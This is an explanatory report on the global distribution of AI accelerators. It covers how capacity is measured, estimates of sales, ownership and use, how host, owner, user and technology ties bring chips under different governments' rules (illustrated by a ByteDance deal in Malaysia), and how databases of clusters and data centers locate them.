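# Where the World's AI Accelerators Are, and Whose Rules Cover Them

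## What is being counted, and whose rules can apply to it?

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip designed for the massive parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware. The chips are in many countries, and companies from other countries often own or rent them, so several governments can have some say over the same chip. The share of the world's capacity that falls under one country's rules therefore depends on which connections to that country one counts.

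Developers train the most capable models on GPU clusters, which link thousands of accelerators through fast networking so they can work on one task. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips and supplies them with electricity and cooling. One campus can hold several clusters for different customers, and a cluster can also span several sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing that works as a single system, wherever its parts are.

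The distribution of AI accelerators matters for AI safety because a government can inspect, license or shut down only the computing that its laws cover. A strict domestic rule does little to stop a developer who can train a dangerous model on chips those laws don't cover.

### Why governments regulate the chips

Data and algorithms are as necessary to AI as chips are, but anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through computing power on this difference.

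Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A single accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a big site needs a large grid connection and cooling plant, and usually a long permitting process. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that consumed up to dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) that one campus in Johor, Malaysia, now has 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment alone. Inspectors who get inside such a site can count the chips and look up their performance on a specification sheet.

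Accelerators are also expensive and depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and frontier projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. TSMC, which operates mostly in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge accelerators. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and on fast memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government that can influence one of these companies can therefore affect most of the world's supply.

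Satellite images can reveal a data center but not which models run in it, and most data centers mix AI with other work. To learn what a data center is running, a government needs the owner's cooperation, which raises privacy problems. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that a state could build underground, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer, and that developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

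### Units of capacity

Accelerators differ so much in performance that a plain count means little. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

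A country's share of the world's AI accelerators can change a great deal with the unit of measurement. Suppose two countries hold 100,000 Nvidia chips each, and nobody else holds any. Country A has P100s, released in 2016, and Country B has H100s, released in 2022. Country A has half of the chips. Epoch AI gives release prices of $5,700 for the P100 and $34,000 for the H100, so Country A's share is about 14% by price. Nvidia's specifications put the power draw at 300 and 700 watts, so its share is 30% by power. Epoch AI also finds that the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which makes Country A's share of computing capacity about 1%.

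| Measure | Country A (P100) | Country B (H100) | Country B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Electric power of the chips | 30 MW | 70 MW | 70% |
| Purchase price | $570 million | $3.4 billion | 86% |
| Computing power | about 1,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 99% |

These two models are six years of chip development apart, and real countries hold a mix of chips, but the gap remains in less extreme cases. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. If one hall were filled with B200s and another with A100s, and both had equal power, the B200 hall would hold about three quarters of their combined computing power. Nvidia accounted for about half of all accelerators sold by late 2025, but over 66% of the computing capacity. Shares of data center projects also differ from shares of investment. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign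 Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of these projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value.

Each unit has a weakness. H100e is based on rated performance, but real workloads also depend on memory and communication between chips. The choice of unit even changes the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one-year growth in world capacity at 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations and 4.6-fold on an index of how well the hardware can run AI agents.

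Data centers are usually measured in megawatts, since the available power limits how much equipment a building can run. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* gives 100 megawatts as the usual threshold for a "hyperscale" site. But a megawatt figure can refer to the chips, the servers around them or the whole facility. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the chips alone draw 14 megawatts, while Sastry and colleagues put the complete servers at more than 25, excluding cooling and storage.

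A country with many Google TPUs looks smaller in dollars than in computing power. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but it has valued TPUs at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom.

### Stock and flow

The stock is all the capacity that exists on a given date, and the flow is what buyers added over a period. Epoch AI estimates the flow from chip companies' revenue, disclosures and prices, and adds up the quarters to get the stock. It counts a chip when the customer has it ready to install, which can be some time before it runs. It does not subtract retired chips, because it reasons that growth has been too fast for them to matter much.

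The computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady rate of growth, chips sold in the past year would make up 60% of total computing power (1 − 1/2.5), and those sold in the past two years 84%. A rule that covered all new shipments but no older chips would therefore apply to well over half of total capacity after one year. For the same reason, an estimate of a country's share of the total can go out of date within months.

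### Four ties between a chip and a government

Two principles of international law largely determine which states' rules can apply to a chip. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens within its borders, so the host country, where the chip physically is, can claim jurisdiction over it. Most maps of AI capacity are also based on physical location. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), for example, sorts countries by whether the large cloud companies have GPUs there that are suitable for training, GPUs more suitable for running finished models, or no GPUs.

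Under the nationality principle, a state may also regulate its own companies when they act abroad, so the country where a chip's owner has its headquarters has a claim. If a different firm operates the data center, that firm's home country has a similar claim. Public records often leave the identities of both owner and operator unclear. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of their projects, and Epoch AI lists the chip owner at the Johor campus as unknown.

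Many AI companies rent their computing, so the user of a chip can be a different party from its owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore treats the computing a developer uses separately from the computing it owns. Under the nationality principle, the government of the country where the user is headquartered also has a claim to jurisdiction, and other governments can refuse the user access because of where it is headquartered.

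The last tie is the origin of the technology. The United States applies its export rules to advanced chips based on American technology even after they have left the country, whether they move between foreign countries or change hands within one.

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes between where data centers are located, the nationality of their owners and the nationality of the chip vendors. It leaves out the user's nationality, which matters most when a company rents chips abroad that it could not import.

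Any of these ties supports a claim of jurisdiction, so several governments may claim the same data center. Richardson and colleagues stress that such a claim may give a government little control. Whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of the chips depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

### A data hall in Malaysia

A deal that the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 involves all four ties. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Based on Nvidia's specifications, that is roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100e, and the hardware would cost around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud was to own and operate the chips. Law (2026), in *ByteDance Gains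 Access To NVIDIA Blackwell-Powered AI Chips*, describes it as a Singapore company with a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. These chips would be counted under Malaysia in a tally by host country, Singapore by owner, China by user and the United States by technology.

Malaysia has the most direct physical control over the hall, but does not necessarily use it. In June 2025 the trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions", as Fortune (2025) reported. The ministry also offered to help other governments monitor trade covered by their export controls. Singapore can regulate Aolani as a company. China can give orders to ByteDance, and its laws require Chinese companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

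The US claim about what its rules cover changed during the year. BIS, the US export control agency, had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping Nvidia chips to Malaysia typically needed no license either, and Nvidia said the ByteDance arrangement complied with the rules.

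The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It added Malaysia to the countries to which exports of advanced chips require a license, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the US. It also requires a license, anywhere in the world, for chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centers already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. The new rule brought services of that kind, if large enough, under US rules even though the chips stayed where they were.

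Each tie can now change the result separately. If an American company owned the hall, the license requirement for Malaysia would no longer apply, subject to reporting, but the one for Chinese users would remain. If a Japanese company rented the chips from Aolani, only the requirement for Malaysia would remain.

### Supply, operator and developer rules

Governments can also regulate chips at different stages, and what "covered by a rule" means depends on the stage. Supply rules determine who may receive accelerators, usually through export licenses. Because so few companies make accelerators, a supply rule can keep large numbers of them out of a country, but it has little effect on chips that have already arrived or on what their owners compute with them. Governments sometimes extend these rules to how chips are used by attaching conditions to a license. A January 2026 BIS rule on certain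 exports to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Operator rules place duties on those who run data centers, such as identifying customers or reporting very large uses. They can cover chips that are already installed, and an operator can cut off a customer at once. But an operator cannot easily tell what a customer is computing, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) lists verifying workloads and chip locations among the open technical problems. A customer can also move to an operator in a country with no such duties.

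Developer rules apply to companies that build AI models, and often take effect once the computation used in training passes a threshold. They can require safety measures wherever the developer rents its chips, so the location of the hardware matters less. They are hard to enforce against a developer with no presence in the country that makes them. They also do less once a model is in circulation, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. ByteDance is within reach of more governments than the Malaysian hall would suggest. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder. Those offices give the governments of Singapore and the United States some hold on the company as a developer.

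## How much capacity exists, and who owns it?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the AI Chip Sales database to put the capacity of all accelerators sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI reported in November 2026, the total passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026 and will exceed 50 million by the end of December. This projection is much less certain than the 2025 figure, so the shares below refer to the end of 2025 unless otherwise dated.

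When Epoch AI released *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the published total was just over 15 million H100e. Those chips alone would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average power consumption of New York City. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that.

### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025) describes a separate method of estimating sales for each of the five chip designers in the database.

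Nvidia reports its data center computing revenue every quarter, and the total for the nine months to October 2025 was $111 billion. The researchers assume that 95–99% of this is hardware, and they split it among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales mix. They then divide each model's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts to estimate the number of chips, and convert that number to H100e.

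Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion worth of B300s, one of its newer chips, in the third quarter of 2025. At an average price of $43,000, that is about 541,000 chips. Each B300 has the computing power of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales added 1.37 million H100e. Because the price and sales mix are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges, then reports the median and a 90% interval. For that quarter's B300s, the interval is 1.16 to 1.61 million H100e.

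Google obtains its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so the estimate of how many it has starts with Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, about 65% of it from custom accelerators. Google probably paid about $12 billion of that custom accelerator revenue. To find the price of a TPU, the researchers estimate what it costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, for instance, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. They estimate that a TPUv7 sells for about $12,000, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50% more TPUv7s.

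AMD does not usually separate AI chips from its other data center products, but it disclosed that AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Amazon publishes less, so the early 2026 estimate started with two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, where Epoch AI counted about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The researchers assumed these were around half of the total, which gave 2.5 million. For Huawei, they compared other analysts' shipment counts. The counts for 2025 ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the researchers chose a number close to the higher one.

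The table gives the resulting capacity for each designer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold over 13 million H100e. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, gives almost 4 million for Google's TPUs. The other rows add up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and assume that AMD sold as much in the fourth quarter of 2025 as in the third.

| Designer | Main evidence | Capacity sold by the end of 2025 |
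|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, divided by estimated prices | over 13 million H100e |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, divided by estimated prices | almost 4 million H100e |
| Amazon | Size of two large campuses | about 1.9 million H100e |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue, divided by estimated prices | about 1.2 million H100e |
| Huawei | Analysts' shipment counts | about 0.7 million H100e |

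Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on the largest number. He announced that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China. His figure for the newer Blackwell generation was 6 million, but Nvidia counts the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the number of chips is 3 million. Josh You and colleagues had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Using Nvidia's numbers instead would raise the world total by about 0.9 million H100e, or 5%.

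The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, the researchers fixed an error in their model, found that it now estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had announced, and raised their price assumptions to lower the estimate. That month they also assumed a faster switch to newer TPU models, which raised their estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%.

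The Amazon estimate may be too high. Epoch AI notes that Amazon has since disclosed deploying 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, not the 2.5 million estimated earlier. Some of the difference could be chips that Amazon had received but not yet installed. If none of it is, the world total is about 0.7 million H100e too high, which nearly cancels the shortfall for Nvidia.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures. Adding up the low and high estimates separately for all five designers gives a world total of roughly 17 to 24 million H100e. This range is cautiously wide, because errors for different designers should partly offset each other.

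### What the total leaves out

AI Chip Sales omits smaller designers, including Meta, which develops its own accelerators with Broadcom, and several Chinese companies besides Huawei. Meta paid Broadcom about $1 billion in 2024, around a seventh of what Google paid, and some of Meta's payment may have been for other products.

The database also includes retired chips in its total. Accelerators last perhaps three to six years, so owners have probably scrapped some of the oldest. Epoch AI counts about 1.6 million H100e sold before 2024, and removing all of them would lower the end-of-2025 total by only about 8%.

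The delay between delivery and operation makes a much bigger difference. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reported in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery. By late that year, this took only weeks. Nvidia can book a sale before that delivery, when its chips reach the company that builds them into servers. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or 12 million if they start two quarters after.

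The right total depends on the rule. Supply rules apply before anyone plugs in a chip, so the 20 million total fits them. For operator rules, 12 to 16 million is the better base.

### Two growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every seven months. This seems to contradict its finding that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months.

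Both rates come from quarterly sales. The 3.3 is the slope of a trend line through sales since 2022, although its caption refers to total capacity. The rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and with the arrival of the H100, and only a trend line that starts before 2024 includes that surge.

Missing data also makes the longer trend look steeper than it was. The figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, so they leave out these companies' earlier sales. Epoch AI considers this unimportant because the three made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. However, its own quarterly table shows them with about 25% of the capacity sold in the same period, though partly because it spreads Amazon's 2024 chips evenly over the year. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone grew about 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared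 with 4.1-fold for all five designers.

| Year | Capacity sold in the year | Growth in sales | Total at year end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million H100e | 4.6-fold | 1.6 million H100e | – |
| 2024 | 5.3 million H100e | 4.1-fold | 6.9 million H100e | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 13–14 million H100e | 2.5- to 2.7-fold | about 20 million H100e | about 3-fold |

Total capacity has been growing faster than annual sales, but the gap is closing. If total capacity grew by a factor *r* last year and annual sales now grow by a factor *g*, total capacity grows this year by a factor of 1 + *g*(1 − 1/*r*). With *r* at 4.4 in 2024 and *g* at 2.5, this gives 2.9 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. These results fit the growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, which was roughly threefold in 2025 and then 2.6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the growth of total capacity will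 also settle at 2.5-fold a year.

Growth of about 2.5-fold a year is roughly what spending would suggest. The hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by around 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. Together these imply about 2.2-fold growth a year (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI finds that some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as of its quarter ending in July 2026.

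### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners database treats every TPU sold through 2025 as Google's and every Trainium chip as Amazon's. These chips make up more than a quarter of world capacity, and their owners are known even though their number is uncertain.

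Nvidia's customers are harder to identify. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among companies using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, if Meta had bought a constant 11% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia's share of Meta's spending would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. It attributes 21% to Microsoft, around 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

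These parts roughly reproduce the headline share. If the five companies bought 55–60% of Nvidia's 13 million H100e, they had 7 to 8 million. Adding the TPUs, the Trainium chips and most of AMD's output brings them to about 14 million, close to 70% of the total. An error of five percentage points in their share of Nvidia's sales would change the result by only about three points, so the finding that they own most of the world's capacity is fairly secure. The split among the individual companies is less certain, especially for Oracle, which few analysts cover.

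Epoch AI defines ownership loosely because it wants to track which companies control computing power. It counts some chips as a technology company's own even if outside investors own part of them through a joint venture. It counts chips that an AI developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

The remaining owners include many other US firms. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had about 3% of world capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably had more. Including these two, US companies owned at least 77% and at most about 95%, since Chinese companies owned about 5%. Much of the uncertainty comes from smaller cloud companies, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and from what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects that governments outside the US support. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies own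 most of them, but Epoch AI does not break them down by the owners' nationality.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's other customers increased their purchases faster than the hyperscalers did. Google will also no longer automatically own every new TPU, since Broadcom planned to start selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026. These sales could soon shift a lot of capacity, since Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

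### Owners and users

For rules on AI developers, the relevant measure is the capacity they use rather than the capacity they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five US developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
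| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all capacity sold, 38% of operating capacity with a delay of one quarter, and 51% with a delay of two quarters. Rules that applied only to these five developers would not cover roughly half to two thirds of the world's capacity. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and scientific work. Chinese developers hold some of it, but the database does not yet cover them, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026)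 explains.

The estimate for OpenAI has the firmest basis, because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, within 6% of the estimate based on power.

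The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and partly contradictory. Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. In it, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which is about three quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's.

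Google's and Meta's capacity is difficult to divide among each company's different uses. Google DeepMind probably used about a third of Google's capacity, since Google rents out a large part and uses some of the rest for search, advertising and other products. The interval for DeepMind is wide because Google publishes little about how it divides its capacity.

The developer using a data center can also change while its owner and location stay the same. By May 2026, xAI had agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Any duties that depend on who trains a model there passed to Anthropic with the cluster.

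### What company accounts reveal about location

The hyperscalers' 71% is the share of chips they own, which can differ from the share located in the United States because US companies commonly build data centers abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72% of the chips have ended up in the United States, and the closeness of the two figures is a coincidence.

Annual reports are a poor check on where the hyperscalers keep their chips. US accounting rules generally require companies, including Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft, to report long-lived assets at home separately from those abroad, but these figures combine accelerators with land, buildings, ordinary servers and other assets.

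If a company has 70% of its property in the United States, measured by value, and accelerators make up 30% of all its property, the US share of its accelerators could be anything from zero to 100%, because the property abroad could be all accelerators or include none. More generally, if *u* is the US share of property and *a* is the accelerator share of property, the US share of accelerators is at least 1 − (1 − *u*)/*a*, or zero if that is negative. With *a* still at 30%, a US property share of 90% would mean that at least two thirds of the accelerators were in the country.

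The 30% figure is probably high for the hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimates that purchases from Nvidia reached about 30% of capital spending at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. Accelerators would be a smaller share of all the property these companies had accumulated by then, because it included land and buildings from before the AI boom. Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025, only about 14% of its capital spending, though it also bought Nvidia chips.

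The bias also varies by company. Amazon has the highest capital spending of any hyperscaler, but a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, so its US share depends partly on where its retail business operates. Oracle leases its data centers, and the "vast majority" of its capital spending is for computing equipment. Its property would therefore be a better guide to where its servers are, though it still wouldn't show which ones contain accelerators. Microsoft rents some of its AI capacity from smaller cloud companies, which own the chips.

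Depreciation distorts the picture further. Companies write down servers much faster than buildings, and they do not write down land at all. An accelerator can lose most of its book value while still running. Even a breakdown of accelerators alone would give shares by monetary value, which would understate the computing power of Google's TPUs.

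## Where do cluster databases place the large clusters?

Company accounts do not show where accelerators are, so researchers have also tried to list the world's large clusters. A cluster database records each site's location, owner and estimated capacity, and adding up the sites in each country gives national shares. No list is complete, so the shares depend on which clusters the researchers found.

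The most widely quoted shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of about 500 systems. The United States had about 75% of the dataset's computing power in March 2025, and China had about 15%.

### How the researchers found the systems

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. By March 2025, this meant at least 2,000 H100e.

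The researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched country by country. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. A language model, GPT-4o, extracted names and chip counts from them, which gave about 2,500 possible systems that the researchers checked by hand. They found other systems in the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and worked out how many accelerators each had from its reported number of processor cores. Two analysts searched in Chinese. The team keeps its method for finding Chinese systems confidential because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had been redacted or replaced with malware.

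The full list had 825 entries. Before calculating national shares, the researchers removed 99 that did not meet their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might be spread over several campuses, 15 whose existence was doubtful and 113 that were only planned. That left 470 systems.

The systems in operation totaled 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. By this measure the US had nearly eight times as much computing power as China, but only five times as much by the shares of 75% and 15%, which are based on 16-bit operations. To calculate H100e, Pilz and colleagues took each chip's speed in the fastest number format it supports and compared it with the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A system with no known 8-bit speed therefore counts for only half as much in H100e as in the 16-bit shares, which lowers China's total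 more than the American one. China's share of the dataset in H100e was at most 11%.

The US share also depends partly on one site, xAI's Colossus, which was the largest system at the time and provided more than a fifth of the American total. Without it, the US share would have been about 70%. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15%. The researchers do not know whether the rise was real or only reflected which systems they had found.

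### What uneven coverage would do

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Low coverage would not bias the national shares if it were the same everywhere, but it varied widely between companies and chips. They found 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. They found 20–37% of all H100s and the closely related H200s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

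One can correct for uneven coverage by dividing each country's observed share by the fraction of its capacity in the database, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The table illustrates this with two made-up cases. In the first, the database includes 20% of US capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of the rest. The second swaps the US and Chinese figures.

| Location | Observed share | True share if US coverage was 20% and China's 10% | True share if US coverage was 10% and China's 20% |
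|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 63% | 84% |
| China | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 11% | 7% |

Both cases are within the stated 10–20% coverage, but China's share is three times as large in one as in the other. The results depend only on the ratios between the coverage rates, so halving all three rates would not change them.

The available evidence does not settle whether the dataset overstates or understates China's share. Pilz and colleagues found 10% of China's total 16-bit computing power at the end of 2023 and 20% at the end of 2024, based on an estimate of the total by IDC, a market research firm. Their comparison with worldwide chip production suggests that they found only 9–13% of all accelerators. If the 2024 figure for China is right, the dataset overstates China's share. The missing TPUs would also inflate that share if most of them are in the United States.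 But the researchers found only 3% of the Nvidia Hopper chips that ByteDance reportedly owned and could not identify any of Tencent's, so large Chinese holdings may be missing too.

The researchers consider the national distribution "broadly representative" because they could check it against outside data. That check covers only China, since they found no reliable totals for other countries.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the calculation. Epoch AI published the data as its GPU Clusters database, but removed the names and sources of Chinese systems and rounded their specifications to one significant figure, so 14,900 chips becomes 10,000 and 15,000 becomes 20,000. These rounding errors of up to a third should partly cancel out over many systems, but outsiders still cannot trace a Chinese entry to its source. Epoch AI has since marked the database as deprecated and refers users to a successor.

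### From news reports to satellite images

The successor began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 sites in the United States. The old database relied mainly on what companies and journalists had published. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes satellite images and permits as an independent check on those accounts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers locate data centers. They learn of a possible site from news, company announcements or other databases, then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by the cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. The researchers sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part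 of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio turned up new Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

The researchers also estimate electric power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, size and number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same capacity.

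The researchers also use permits to estimate a site's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so companies normally need an air quality permit that lists the generators' number and size. The generators often have enough capacity for the whole site, but at the largest AI data centers they increasingly don't, so the researchers compare permits with other evidence. For one campus in Abilene, Texas, they had six figures, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

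To convert power to chips, the researchers divide the site's power for computing equipment by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. If a chip draws 1,000 watts and the other equipment adds 74%, 100 megawatts can run about 57,000 chips. The researchers usually do not know the chip model, so they infer it from Epoch AI's estimates of which chips the owner had bought by the previous quarter. The power estimates are therefore independent of the sales and ownership estimates described above, but the H100e figures partly depend on them and cannot serve as a separate check.

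Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was implausible for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

### What the satellite database covers

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even the low end of that interval is well above the old database's coverage of 10–20%.

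Most of the sites are in the United States, including all of the five largest by computing power.

| Site | Owner | Location | Computing power | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | Tennessee | 1.48 million H100e | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 1.02 million H100e | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 0.82 million H100e | 1,037 MW |
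| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 0.77 million H100e | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 0.77 million H100e | 636 MW |

These five sites account for 28% of the power in the database. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, more than any other state. The overview doesn't give percentages by country, but the sites outside the United States include two campuses in Malaysia. Epoch AI has also analyzed Huawei's data center in Horinger, China.

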